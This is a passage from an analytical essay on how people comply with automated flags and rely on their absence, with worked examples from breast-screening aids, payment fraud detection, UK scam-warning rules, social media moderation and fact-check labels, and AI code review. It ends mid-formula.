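There are reasons for caution about this result. None of the experiments had a group without the aid, so they can't measure reliance directly. Oddly, participants who saw "Cancer Likely" on some images and nothing on the others missed more cancers on images with the message than on images without it. The researchers could not explain this, and it probably exaggerated the difference between formats in how much flags mattered. These extra misses can't explain why participants missed more cancers overall when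 every image had a message, because they occurred in the other format. The participants also had no medical training, and cancers were far more common than in real screening. In the German programme, radiologists found about 6 cancers per 1,000 women.

Kunar, Montana and Watson (2024) included the missing baseline in *Increasing transparency of computer-aided detection impairs decision-making in visual search*. They gave 645 people a similar task with 12 cancers in 200 images. One group had no aid, and six had an aid that put a red box on suspicious areas and gave no message elsewhere. The aid correctly marked 33%, 67% or 83% of the cancers. None of the six aided groups differed significantly from the unaided group in total misses, but this doesn't show that people ignored silence, because correct boxes may have prevented some misses while silence caused others. The most accurate aid left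 only one cancer per participant without any box, which is too few to measure reliance well.

Half of the aided groups knew what share of cancers the aid would mark. This information did not reduce misses, and it increased false alarms with the two less accurate aids. Adding an accuracy figure to an all-clear might therefore do little to make people search more carefully, although the study did not test this.

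It may be more useful to have people search each image before they see the aid's marks. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* (Kunar, 2022) reports an experiment in which this order reduced missed cancers overall and did not increase false alarms. The German software follows this order for its alerts but not for its "normal" tags, which radiologists can see in their worklist before they open the images. Eisemann and colleagues suggest that these tags could reduce unnecessary recalls because radiologists may be less inclined to recall a woman whose examination is tagged normal. The tags could also make radiologists overlook a cancer in such an examination.

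However, trained readers don't always accept an AI's conclusion. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) examined how second readers responded to a first opinion from either an AI or a person. When the first opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. The wrong opinions included both false suspicions and false all-clears, so the result doesn't show how often readers would catch a cancer that the AI had explicitly ruled out.

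## Blocked and permitted payments in fraud detection

Payments fit the alarm model better than most things AI systems screen, because each is either fraudulent or genuine and goes through unless something stops it. The software itself, an analyst or the customer may respond to a flag. The chance that anyone discovers a miss ranges from high for a stolen card to very low for laundered money.

### From score to decision

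*On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods* (Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues, 2022) describes the system at a large online merchant. A machine-learning model gave each card transaction a risk score from 0 to 1,000. The merchant automatically approved transactions that scored under 500 (82.1% of the total) and automatically declined the riskiest 3.2%, using a threshold of 617. Fraud analysts reviewed those in between, plus some that met other rules. An analyst could approve a transaction, reject it or escalate it to a senior colleague, who might contact the customer.

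The analyst's decision, called a disposition, can then become the transaction's label, "fraudulent" or "genuine". Other labels come from cardholders who dispute a charge. Engineers use these labels to measure how well the model works and to train the next version.

In this system, different parties comply with flags and rely on silence. No individual complies when a payment is blocked automatically, because the merchant decided in advance to act on every score that high. In the review band, analysts comply to the extent that a flag makes them reject payments they would otherwise have approved. The merchant shows organisational reliance when it lets low-scoring payments through without review. If a bank shows its customer a scam warning, the customer can comply by not paying.

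### One million payments

Suppose a bank handles a million payments, 1,000 of them fraudulent. Its system flags 80% of the frauds and 0.5% of the genuine payments.

| | Fraudulent | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 800 | 4,995 | 5,795 |
| Silent | 200 | 994,005 | 994,205 |
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 | 1,000,000 |

The PPV is 800/5,795, or 13.8%, so about six flags in seven are false. The NPV is 99.98%, which means roughly one in 5,000 unflagged payments is fraudulent.

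These figures count payments, but *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* (2018) points out that the ultimate aim is to find compromised cards, and one card can have many transactions. If a bank flags only the third fraudulent purchase on a card, it has found the compromised card despite missing two fraudulent payments.

Whether the bank should block all 5,795 flagged payments depends on what each type of error costs. For their merchant, Amarasinghe and colleagues put the cost of approving a fraud at three times the payment's value, which allows for penalties and the further fraud that lax checks attract. They put the cost of rejecting a genuine payment at 0.8 times its value, mostly from lost sales. If the bank had the same costs and all its payments were the same size, blocking every flagged payment would avoid losses worth 2,400 payments and cause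 losses worth 3,996.

With those costs, blocking is worthwhile only when the chance of fraud is above 0.8/(0.8 + 3), or 21%. The bank would do better to block only the highest-scoring payments and have people review the other flagged ones. This is a good reason to have two thresholds, and it means that many flags call for a review rather than a block.

### How analysts use a risk score

Amarasinghe and colleagues tested what the model's score adds to an analyst's judgement. Three professional fraud analysts judged past transactions from the merchant's review band, about 15% of which were fraudulent. They first saw only the transaction data, then also the score, and finally various explanations as well. Each condition used 500 transactions.

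| | Data only | Data and score |
|---|---|---|
| Approved | 71.7% | 80.8% |
| Rejected | 22.4% | 17.0% |
| Escalated | 5.9% | 2.2% |
| Share of frauds caught | 48.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of genuine payments wrongly rejected | 18.7% | 12.0% |
| Average time | 79 seconds | 51 seconds |

The score made analysts more willing to approve payments. They rejected fewer genuine ones but caught hardly any more fraud. The revenue lost through wrong decisions fell from 9.5% to 8.9% of what perfect decisions would have earned, which was not statistically significant. The researchers counted each escalation as ten extra minutes, so the drop in escalations alone would account for about 22 of the 28 seconds saved.

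This experiment doesn't measure compliance with the flag itself, because the transactions in both conditions came from the review band and the analysts knew that the system had flagged every one as suspicious. The conditions differed in whether the analysts also saw a score for how suspicious each transaction was. A middling score may have reassured them. The analysts also went through the conditions in the same order, so practice may explain part of the improvement.

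*How can I choose an explainer* (2021), an earlier experiment with the same analysts, used 200 transactions for each of the first two conditions and raised the share of fraud to 50%. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that the score made analysts faster but much less accurate in that study. If the score makes analysts more willing to approve payments, it would help when 15% of payments are fraudulent and hurt when half are. Neither study tested this explanation, but the contrast is a reason to be cautious about alarm experiments in which half the trials contain a hazard.

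Three standard methods of explaining the score, by showing which details had raised or lowered it, made analysts slower on the whole and no better at the task. Explanations built from random or irrelevant details gave similar results. Analysts said they felt more confident with the genuine explanations, but they escalated about as many payments as with the score alone.

At 51 seconds each, reviewing the 5,795 flagged payments in the million-payment example would take about 83 hours. Reviewing the unflagged payments would take more than 14,000 hours, so the bank has little choice but to rely on silence for nearly all of them.

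### Frauds that never get a label

If the bank labels only the payments its system flagged, its records will include the 800 frauds the system caught but not the 200 it missed, so the system will appear to have missed none. This is the selective-labels problem, in which the decisions being evaluated also determine which outcomes become known.

Customers usually report some of the missed frauds. The system's apparent catch rate then depends on how many:

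Apparent catch rate = 800 / (800 + 200 × share of missed frauds reported)

| Share of missed frauds reported | Frauds on record | Apparent catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 800 | 100% |
| 50% | 900 | 89% |
| 90% | 980 | 82% |
| 100% | 1,000 | 80% |

Card theft should be towards the bottom of this table, because the cardholder can see a purchase they didn't make. But *On some studies of Fraud Detection Pipeline and related issues* (2022) notes that some customers rarely check their statements.

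Victims are slower to report authorised push payment (APP) scams, in which a fraudster tricks someone into sending money. According to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK payments regulator commissioned, victims may take 18 months on average to report investment scams. The evaluation also cites a survey in which only half of APP scam victims sought reimbursement.

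Money laundering is even harder to label, because the people making the payments are often part of the crime and have no reason to complain. *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) describes a laundering simulation in which only 14.5% of criminal payments ever received a confirmed label. Laundering variants designed to evade detection received confirmed labels about half as often as standard variants. These rates are not estimates for real banks, but they illustrate how a system judged on confirmed cases may look good because it finds the kinds of laundering that investigators already know how to recognise.

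Delay can even reverse an apparent trend. Frontier Economics found that the monthly value of APP scams was about 21% lower after new UK rules took effect in October 2024 than in 2023. UK Finance, the banks' trade association, reported that APP fraud rose by 19% from 2024 to 2025. The two comparisons use different base years. Frontier also counted scams by the date of the payment, while UK Finance counted them by the date the firm closed the claim, so UK Finance's 2025 total includes scams from earlier years.

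*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) separates this kind of lag from bias, explaining that measured performance is merely out of date when label delays and gaps have nothing to do with the model's decisions or the true labels. It becomes biased when the decisions or the true labels affect which labels arrive, so waiting longer won't reveal the frauds that nobody reports.

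Missing labels also affect training. If engineers treat every unreported payment as genuine, the 200 missed frauds become examples of what the next model should let through. Investigators can make this worse by always checking the riskiest payments first, which catches the most fraud today but teaches them little about the rest. *Streaming Active Learning Strategies for Real-Life Credit Card Fraud Detection* describes this as a trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

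Automatic blocks can hide false alarms. A declined payment never leads to a disputed charge, so the merchant may not discover that it was genuine. For a merchant that blocks many payments and hears promptly about stolen cards, false alarms may be harder to count than missed fraud.

A flagged case without a fraud label may still be fraud. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) examined a random sample of 20 accounts from 385 that its method had flagged but nobody had labelled as fraudulent. About 15 months later, all 20 had been deactivated, and the case notes were consistent with payment fraud. The sample is small, but the result suggests that at least 86% of the 385 were probably bad accounts. Counting them as false alarms would have made the method's PPV look far too low.

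### Auditing silent payments

The most direct remedy is to investigate a random sample of unflagged payments. Because the sample doesn't depend on the scores, the share of fraud in it is an unbiased estimate of the share among all unflagged payments, as long as investigators can recognise fraud.

Missed frauds are hard to find by audit because they are rare. In the million-payment example, an audit of 5,000 unflagged payments would find one fraud on average, with a 37% chance of finding none. The bank would need to check about 50,000 to find ten.

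The bank can use its checks better by reviewing more of the payments that scored just below the threshold. Suppose 20,000 such payments contain 120 of the 200 missed frauds. A random sample of 2,500 of them would find about 15. Each sampled payment represents eight, so the bank would correctly estimate 120 frauds in the group. It should still sample the other 974,205 payments, which contain the remaining 80 frauds, because a new type of fraud may score very low, but 2,500 checks there would probably find nothing.

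An audit also misses any fraud that its investigators fail to recognize. The analysts in Amarasinghe and colleagues' experiment caught about half the frauds they reviewed. If auditors did no better, they would estimate 100 missed frauds instead of 200. Contacting the customer should settle most cases of card theft, but a scam victim may insist that a payment is genuine, and a money launderer certainly will.

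For blocked payments, the equivalent is to let a small random share through and see which ones customers dispute. This costs money when the payments are fraudulent, and a bank could hardly justify it if customers bore the loss. It would be safer for the bank to contact a random sample of the people whose payments it blocked.

Audits go out of date as fraudsters change their methods, so *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation* (2026) makes automating each action conditional on how much audit evidence there is and how recent it is. Under this approach, a bank must have enough recent evidence about a group of payments before it stops reviewing them, and a good result from two years ago may not be sufficient.

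### Warnings to the person paying

Authorised push payment (APP) scams pose a different compliance problem, because the person who receives the flag wants to make the payment. The victim may believe that it will secure a flat or protect their savings, and the scammer may have told them to expect a warning and ignore it. Payment firms told Frontier Economics that in higher-risk cases their specialist teams often had to speak to the customer directly, which they called "breaking the spell".

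The value of payments abandoned after warnings is only limited evidence that the warnings stopped them. Finextra's *NAB scam warnings help Australians abandon suspect payments* reports that, over two months, National Australia Bank customers abandoned A$48.5 million of payments after receiving its alerts. To calculate compliance, we would also need to know how many similar payments customers abandon without an alert. Some of the abandoned payments may have been genuine, and customers may have made others later by a different route. The bank could get a better estimate by randomly assigning customers to different versions of the warning and tracking completed payments and later fraud reports.

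Only 33% of UK adults said they read their bank's fraud warnings before making a payment, according to a survey described in Finextra's *Banks scam warnings failing to stop their customers taking risks*. *Using behavioural economics to understand and prevent APP fraud*, a paper on the Payment Systems Regulator's website, suggests that habit and mental fatigue make warnings less effective. It raises the possibility of targeting risky payments and removing warnings from safe ones.

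That advice fits the alarm model. A warning on every payment is not really a flag, because it doesn't distinguish one payment from another. Its PPV is the overall rate of fraud, and a customer who ignores it loses no information. Frontier Economics puts APP scam losses since October 2024 at £116 for every £1 million sent through Faster Payments, the UK's near-instant transfer system. Even if warnings appeared on only a tenth of the money sent and that tenth included every scam, only about £1 in every £860 sent with a warning would be lost to a scam.

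Frontier also found that UK firms had introduced more targeted warnings since 2023, but many had improved their monitoring or delayed risky payments as well, so the fall in scams can't show how much the warnings contributed. The regulator's public dashboard counts claims and refunds, not warnings, so it can't be used to calculate what share of warnings were correct.

### The UK standard of caution

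Since October 2024, UK payment firms have had to reimburse most victims of domestic APP scams, up to £85,000 per claim. The sending and receiving firms share the cost equally. A firm can refuse if the customer was grossly negligent in failing to meet a "consumer standard of caution", which includes taking account of the firm's interventions. The exception does not cover customers the firm identifies as vulnerable to the scam.

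Under the Payment Systems Regulator's *Authorised push payment fraud reimbursement* (2023), an intervention must be specific to the customer, the scam and the transaction, and must clearly convey how likely the firm thinks it is that the payment is a scam. Standard warnings that accompany most similar payments don't count. Having regard to an intervention means weighing it before deciding whether to pay. A customer who then pays anyway is not automatically grossly negligent, and the firm has to prove gross negligence. In Meyer's terms, the rule requires customers to consider the flag but not to comply with it.

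The consumer group Which? opposed even this, objecting in its *PSR consultation on Authorised push payment scams* that firms would not have to show that their warnings worked for different kinds of customers. It had reason to worry about how firms would use the rule. Its *Banks denying refunds to scam victims who ignore new warnings* had accused banks of shifting responsibility onto customers to avoid paying refunds under an earlier voluntary code. A warning that rarely stops a scam could still protect a bank by giving it grounds to refuse a refund.

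Some payment firms wanted customers to have a duty to obey warnings. The Payment Systems Regulator rejected this in *Fighting authorised push payment scams* (2023). It said that interventions play an important role in preventing scams, but changed its wording from "warnings" to "interventions" to make clear that firms may also need to pause or reject a payment. It added that a firm can't make a customer wholly responsible for judging the risk simply by discussing the payment with them.

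So far, firms have seldom used the exception. The Payment Systems Regulator (2026) reports that they rejected 3% of claims for insufficient care in the 18 months to March 2026, and 2% in the first quarter of 2026. These figures cover the whole standard, including late reporting, so ignored warnings can account for only part of them. But Frontier Economics found that one firm had rejected more than 25% of claims for this reason, while others had rejected none. A victim's risk of being blamed for ignoring a warning therefore depends partly on where they bank.

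The regulator also takes the low rejection rate as a sign that customers have not become significantly less careful now that they can expect a refund. The rate is weak evidence of how customers behave, because it measures firms' decisions, and firms told Frontier that the exception was hard to use even when they thought a customer had been careless. A better reason to doubt that refunds have made people careless is that only 24% of consumers in a January 2025 survey knew the policy existed.

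The rules also give firms a stronger reason to flag payments, since they now bear more of the cost of missed fraud. If they respond by lowering their thresholds, a smaller share of their warnings will be correct, and customers may take less notice. Frontier found that stronger controls had added some friction, mainly for higher-risk payments, but it found little evidence of wider harm. The Payment Systems Regulator plans to consult in December 2026 on whether firms need clearer guidance on the standard of caution, and to publish its decision in May 2027 (*APP scams policy roadmap*, 2026).

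## Flagged posts and posts left alone in content moderation

Like a bank, a social media platform screens far more items than its staff could review. A bank's customer may notice a missed fraud on a statement, but the people harmed by a missed post are often readers who don't know whether anyone checked it. Moderators see the posts that software or users have flagged, while readers see only the posts that stayed up.

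### How a post reaches a moderator

In a typical system, a classifier (software that sorts posts into categories) scores how likely each post is to break a rule. The platform automatically removes the highest-scoring posts, sends some of the uncertain ones to moderators, and leaves the rest up. *HateBuffer* (2025) gives YouTube and Spotify as examples of platforms that sort comments into groups such as public, held for review and likely spam, and have people make the final decision on ambiguous ones.

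Readers can still report a post that the classifier left alone, so user reports act as a second detector. Meta's *Our Approach to Addressing Bullying and Harassment* (2021) explains that the company, which owns Facebook and Instagram, depends on reports to find bullying because the same insult can be a joke between close friends and harassment from anyone else. But a hateful post in a private group may never be reported if all the members agree with it.

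Software can also withdraw a flag. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025), the company uses large language models to take some posts out of its review queues when it is highly confident that they break no rule. Suppose a queue holds 1,000 posts, 400 of which break a rule, and the model clears 300 posts, including 3 that break one. The queue's PPV, the share of its posts that break a rule, rises from 40% to 57%, so moderators have more reason to trust the remaining flags. The 3 bad posts stay up without a moderator seeing them, and readers can't tell them from posts that nobody flagged.

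### What moderators do with a flag

To measure moderators' compliance, researchers need to show the same posts to some moderators with the classifier's output and to others without it. A platform's ordinary records are little help, because moderators rarely see posts that no person or system has flagged.

The form of a flag probably affects how moderators respond to it. A verdict such as "hate speech" suggests removal, but a score can support either decision. Amarasinghe and colleagues studied fraud analysts who knew that the system had flagged every payment they saw. The analysts approved more of these payments once they could see the scores. A moderator who learns that a flagged post scored only 55 out of 100 might likewise be more inclined to leave it up. Highlighting the suspicious words could help a moderator find a slur quickly, but could also draw attention away from the sentence that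 shows the writer was quoting someone else.

A moderator's unaided judgement also varies. *Power Echoes* (2026) notes that heavy workloads impair moderators' attention and judgement, and that they may focus too much on some types of content and become less sensitive to others. A tired moderator might benefit more from a flag, or might accept it without reading the post. Both would raise the removal rate, so an experiment needs to include false flags to tell them apart. The overall rate can also hide bias, because the same number of removals could fall more heavily on one side of a dispute. *Power Echoes* examines conflicts between users of unequal status, where AI assistance could reduce moderators' biases or amplify them.

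People can also decide in advance which flags to act on. In *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation*, Lai, Carton and colleagues (2022) applied this idea to content moderation. People write rules that define where they trust the model, and it acts alone on the posts that match. One rule might let it remove any comment containing a particular slur. A moderator who writes such a rule complies with a whole class of flags at once, which saves a great deal of time but repeats any mistake in the rule on every matching post.

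Meta is moving more of its enforcement to AI. Its *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) says the company will do this only where a system has consistently outperformed existing methods in tests. People will still make the most complex and consequential decisions, including final rulings on appeals against disabled accounts. Compliance then becomes mostly a choice the organisation makes when it sets up the system, as with automatic blocks on payments.

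### What platforms publish about their errors

Meta estimates the PPV of its removals and publishes it as "precision". Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that reviewers label a sample of the content Meta has acted on, and the company calculates what share broke its rules. Precision was around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of the first half of 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). The figure covers decisions by both software and people, so it doesn't measure how accurate the flags were when they reached moderators, or how often moderators corrected them.

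Wrongful removals look much smaller as a share of all posts than as a share of removals. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says that about one removal in ten was a mistake, and that less than 0.1% of all content posted was wrongly removed. The two figures are consistent because Meta removed less than 1% of content. Even so, a rate below 0.1% could mean up to 100 million wrongful removals per 100 billion posts, and people posted hundreds of billions that quarter.

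Meta measures misses mainly by prevalence, the share of content views that are views of violating content. In the third quarter of 2021, Meta put the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook at 0.14–0.15%, or 14 to 15 of every 10,000 views. Prevalence reflects how much harmful content people see, but it doesn't give the NPV, because one post with a million views counts as much as a million posts with one view each. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* says that bullying prevalence includes only cases that reviewers can judge without a deeper understanding of the context. The measure therefore leaves out many of the cases that a classifier is most likely to miss.

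Platforms also report what share of the content they removed was found before any user reported it. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) says the company removed more than 159 million scam advertisements in 2025, 92% of them before anyone reported them. The 92% is a share of the advertisements Meta removed, so it would rise if users stopped reporting scams. It leaves out scam advertisements that neither Meta's systems nor its users noticed, just as a bank's records leave out unreported frauds.

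Appeals provide some outside evidence. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, users can challenge a platform's decision, first with the platform and then with an independent body. The European Commission reports that platforms have reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that users appealed internally. Independent bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. Neither percentage estimates the overall error rate, since people are more likely to appeal when they think they have a good case.

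Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body, accepts disputes about potentially violating content that a platform has left online, as well as about removals (*Transparency Report*, 2026). In the year to March 2026, it reviewed 1,400 decisions to leave up content reported as hate speech and overturned 70% of them, according to Euronews (2026). Users had flagged all of this content, so the reversals show that platforms sometimes reject correct reports, but they provide no information about hateful posts that nobody reported.

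### Meta's decision to flag less

In January 2025, Meta announced that its software would focus on illegal and high-severity violations. For less severe ones, it would rely more on users to report posts before it acted. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, not counting its actions against large-scale spam attacks. It also switched off automated systems that made too many errors, raised the thresholds of others, and sometimes required several reviews before a removal.

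These changes deliberately left more posts unflagged and changed what the absence of a flag meant. An abusive post might previously have stayed up because a classifier gave it a low score, but after the changes it might have stayed up because the classifier was switched off and no reader had complained. Meta said it would continue to proactively hide some less severe content, such as bullying, from teenagers, so a post's visibility also depended on the reader's age.

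Meta reported that it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States by the end of March 2025, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75%. But Meta also acted on less content in a range of policy areas, and a platform that removes fewer posts will usually make fewer wrongful removals even if its judgement is no better. For example, a platform that goes from 1,000 removals with 150 mistakes to 500 with 75 has halved its mistakes, but its precision is still 85%. The later precision figures of 91% and 92% are better evidence that Meta's flags improved, although the only figure from before the change is the rough estimate for December 2024.

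Prevalence stayed about the same in most categories. The clearest exception was violent and graphic content on Facebook.

| Quarter | Share of views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Q1 2025 | About 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the work to reduce mistakes |
| Q3 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely changes to reviewer training and workflows, which affected how reviewers labelled the samples |
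| Q4 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjustments to proactive detection |
| Q2 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Real-world events |

Prevalence in this category roughly tripled in 18 months, but the policy can't explain all of that. The best evidence that the policy contributed is that Meta itself attributed an increase in the second quarter of 2025 to its efforts to reduce mistakes. The fall at the end of that year, after the company adjusted its detection, also suggests that the policy contributed. But much of the rise in the third quarter may have come from a change in measurement. The 2026 figures may not be fully comparable either, because Meta said in March that its next reports would use AI tools to help measure prevalence.

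A moderation system can sometimes raise fewer false alarms without missing more violations. The prevalence of adult nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in the last quarter of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta attributes the drop to using large language models to close gaps in enforcement. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, Meta says, AI systems caught more than twice as much violating content as people did and made over 60% fewer mistakes. These are Meta's own results. If they hold up in everyday use, they would suggest that the AI systems separate good posts from bad ones more accurately, which moving a threshold can't achieve.

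### Warnings that make other headlines seem truer

When a platform labels false posts instead of removing them, readers can see its flags and may also draw conclusions from the lack of one. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020), in *The Implied Truth Effect*, tested whether putting warnings on some false headlines makes headlines without warnings seem more accurate.

In their first study, 5,271 Americans recruited online rated the accuracy of 12 true and 12 false political headlines. Half saw no warnings, and the other half saw "Disputed by 3rd Party Fact-Checkers" on six of the false headlines. On a scale from 0 to 1, the warning lowered the average rating of a false headline from 0.220 to 0.187. In the group that saw warnings, the average rating was higher for headlines without one, rising from 0.220 to 0.229 for false headlines and from 0.530 to 0.542 for true ones. This increase, the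 implied truth effect, was statistically significant but very small, about a third of the size of the warning effect.

In the second study, researchers asked 1,568 people who were willing to share political content online whether they would consider sharing each of 32 headlines, half of them false. The researchers explained that fact-checkers had checked 75% of the headlines. One group saw no labels, another saw a red "FALSE" stamp on 12 of the 16 false headlines, and a third also saw a "TRUE" stamp on 12 of the 16 true ones.

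| Headline | No stamps | "FALSE" stamps only | Both stamps |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, stamped | – | 16.1% | 13.7% |
| False, unstamped | 29.8% | 36.2% | 26.9% |
| True, stamped | – | – | 46.0% |
| True, unstamped | 40.9% | 44.5% | 35.2% |

People who saw only "FALSE" stamps were more willing to share the unstamped headlines, including the false ones. Adding "TRUE" stamps slightly reversed this effect. Participants' beliefs about the unstamped headlines fit the same explanation. In the group that saw only "FALSE" stamps, 38.3% thought fact-checkers had checked and verified these headlines, compared with 16.0% in the group that saw both stamps.

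Pennycook and colleagues show with a Bayesian model that a rational reader should trust headlines more when they carry no warning. A simplified version assumes that fact-checkers never label a true headline as false. If q is the share of headlines that are true and t is the share of false headlines that get a label, then:

P(true | no label) = q / [q + (1 − q)(1 − t)]

In the second study, q was 50% and t was 75%, so an unstamped headline in the "FALSE"-only group had an 80% chance of being true. People in that group were right to trust unstamped headlines more on average, though this also made them more likely to share the four false headlines that had no stamp. In the group with both stamps, four true and four false headlines were unstamped, so the lack of a stamp was no longer evidence either way.

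*EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) describes the implied truth effect as persisting even after the labelling policy is explained to readers. If the explanation mentions that a large share of posts are checked, readers have good reason to infer that unlabelled posts are accurate, so the persistence is not very surprising.

On a real platform, fact-checkers reach far fewer headlines. Pennycook and colleagues warn that labels could increase belief in false news overall if fewer than a third of false headlines get one. In the second study, stamps reduced willingness to share the false headlines that had them by 13.7 percentage points and increased willingness to share those that didn't by 6.4. The two effects would cancel out if about 32% of false headlines had stamps. But this assumes that the implied truth effect would be as strong with few stamps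 as it was when three-quarters of false headlines had one. The researchers acknowledge that it may be smaller if people believe most headlines go unchecked.

The formula shows why that belief matters. Suppose half of all headlines are true, labels appear on 10% of the false ones, and readers completely disbelieve any labelled headline.

| What readers think | Belief in an unlabelled headline | Average belief in false headlines |
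|---|---|---|
| There are no labels | 50% | 50% |
| 10% of false headlines get a label | 53% | 47% |
| 75% of false headlines get a label | 80% | 72% |

Under these assumptions, readers who know the true rate are better off with the labels, whatever that rate is. The labels do harm only if readers greatly overestimate how much fact-checkers cover. Real readers don't completely disbelieve every labeled post, so the labels help them less, and a smaller overestimate is enough to make the labels harmful.

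### Labels on AI-generated images

Labels on AI-generated media complicate the inference because they indicate how an image was made, not whether the claim beside it is true. In *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) showed 24 simulated social media posts, each with a claim and an image, to 1,354 people in the United States and the EU. Half the images were AI-generated, and half the claims with each type of image were false. One group saw no labels, another saw "AI-Generated" on every AI image, and a third group saw posts where the labels were wrong one time in three.

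People in the two groups with labels were slightly better at rejecting false claims with AI images. Across all such posts, participants judged the claim correctly 84.9% of the time when the image had a label and 82.1% when it did not. The labelled groups were also less likely to believe true claims with AI images and more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. Overall, they were slightly worse than the unlabelled group at telling true claims from false (p = .046).

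In this experiment, unlike those with fact-check warnings, a missing label was no evidence that a claim was true. In the correctly labelled group, half the claims were false whether or not the image had a label. Participants could not have known this, and outside the experiment they may have good reason to associate realistic AI images with false stories. But misleading captions on genuine photographs are also common, and AI labels are not meant to flag them.

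Höltervennhoff and colleagues suggest two explanations for why people were more likely to believe false claims with human-made images. People may have assumed that the platform would label anything false, or the labels may have made them watch for AI and pay less attention to ordinary deception. Only the first explanation involves trusting the absence of a label. Asking participants what they thought an unlabelled image meant, as Pennycook and colleagues did with headlines, would help distinguish the two.

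Suspicion of the labels didn't prevent the effect. In the group with correct labels, 67.3% said they had noticed unlabeled AI images, although there were none. The researchers point out that the question may have encouraged that answer, but it still suggests that many participants didn't fully trust the labels.

The effect has not appeared in every study. Höltervennhoff and colleagues report that an earlier study by Altay and Gilardi, which put AI labels on news headlines, found no change in how people judged the unlabelled ones. People may respond differently to pictures and text, but two studies with different designs can't establish that. Context may also matter. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* describes an experiment with Airbnb profiles that were all written by people. Presenting a profile as AI-written reduced trust only if participants believed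 they were seeing a mix of AI-written and human-written profiles.

On most real platforms, the lack of an AI label is weaker evidence that an image is real than it was in the experiment. Höltervennhoff and colleagues note that Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and LinkedIn rely largely on users to declare realistic AI content. Some platforms also read metadata that records how an image was made, but taking a screenshot removes that metadata. An unlabelled image may therefore be AI-generated by someone who chose not to declare it, and people trying to deceive others have a strong reason not to.

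YouTube has begun to mark some videos as "captured with a camera" when their metadata confirms it. Like the "TRUE" stamp, this label could make people less likely to assume that unmarked content is authentic, but it might also reduce trust in genuine videos that lack the metadata. In Pennycook and colleagues' second study, willingness to share unstamped true headlines fell from 40.9% to 35.2% when other true headlines had a stamp.

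### Whether readers rely on silence in Meyer's sense

Meyer's terms can be applied to the second headline study because its control group provides the unaided baseline. If the hazard is a false headline and the cautious response is not to share it, compliance was the 13.7-percentage-point drop in sharing when false headlines were stamped "FALSE". Reliance, as Meyer defined it, was the increase in sharing because a headline had no stamp, which was 6.4 points for false headlines and 3.6 for true ones.

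However, a reader has to guess whether anyone checked a post, and for what, whereas a pilot with an ice detector knows which hazard it looks for and can usually assume that it is working. In the first headline study, where participants got no explanation of the labels, 21.5% of those asked thought fact-checkers had verified the unlabelled headlines, while about half thought nobody had checked them yet. Readers who never notice the labels can't rely on their absence. An average effect can therefore combine strong reliance by some readers with none by others.

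The AI-image result is harder to classify. If readers took the lack of an AI label as a sign that a claim was true, they relied on silence about a hazard the system was not designed to detect. The system's NPV for AI images could be 100% even if the claims were false. If the labels merely distracted readers, they were less careful without trusting the silence. The studies measured beliefs and intentions to share, but not whether people opened the article or looked for another source, so they can't show whether silence also led readers to check less.

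Reliance is even harder to measure when a platform removes posts without leaving a trace, because readers see no flags. Researchers would need to compare these readers with similar people who knew their platform was unmoderated. Some people may trust what they see because they assume the platform has removed the worst posts, but researchers can't tell how many do from precision or prevalence figures.

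## Comments and clean reviews in AI code review

Developers who use an AI code reviewer can usually see that it has run, whereas readers of a social media post often can't tell whether any software has checked it. But when the reviewer leaves no comments, developers don't know how thoroughly it checked the code or which suspected faults it didn't report.

### What a comment asks of a developer

Simple AI reviewers send a language model only the lines of code that a pull request adds, changes or removes. Newer reviewers are agents, which can also search the rest of the project and run code. In *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) tested ten models as review agents. The models mostly read and searched, and even the best one ran code in only 9.7% of its steps. The agent lists the problems it finds, and the review tool usually posts them as comments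 on the relevant lines.

A comment is a flag, but acting on it takes more work than acting on a fraud alert with a "block" button. The developer has to understand the claim, check whether it is true, decide whether it matters in this project, and then fix the code or leave it alone. Checking the claim can take longer than fixing the code. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, a talk about OpenAI's code reviewer, Trębacz describes several comments that looked wrong until an hour's investigation showed they were right.

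A clean review, one with no comments, means only that the AI found nothing that met its threshold for reporting, so the code may still have faults. The standard prompt in Yang and colleagues' tests, for example, encouraged models to report only important findings.

### OpenAI's rule for posting a comment

In December 2025, OpenAI published an article with the same title as the talk, about the reviewer it had trained for Codex, its coding agent. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, say they want each comment's expected benefit to outweigh its expected cost:

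Value of a comment = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

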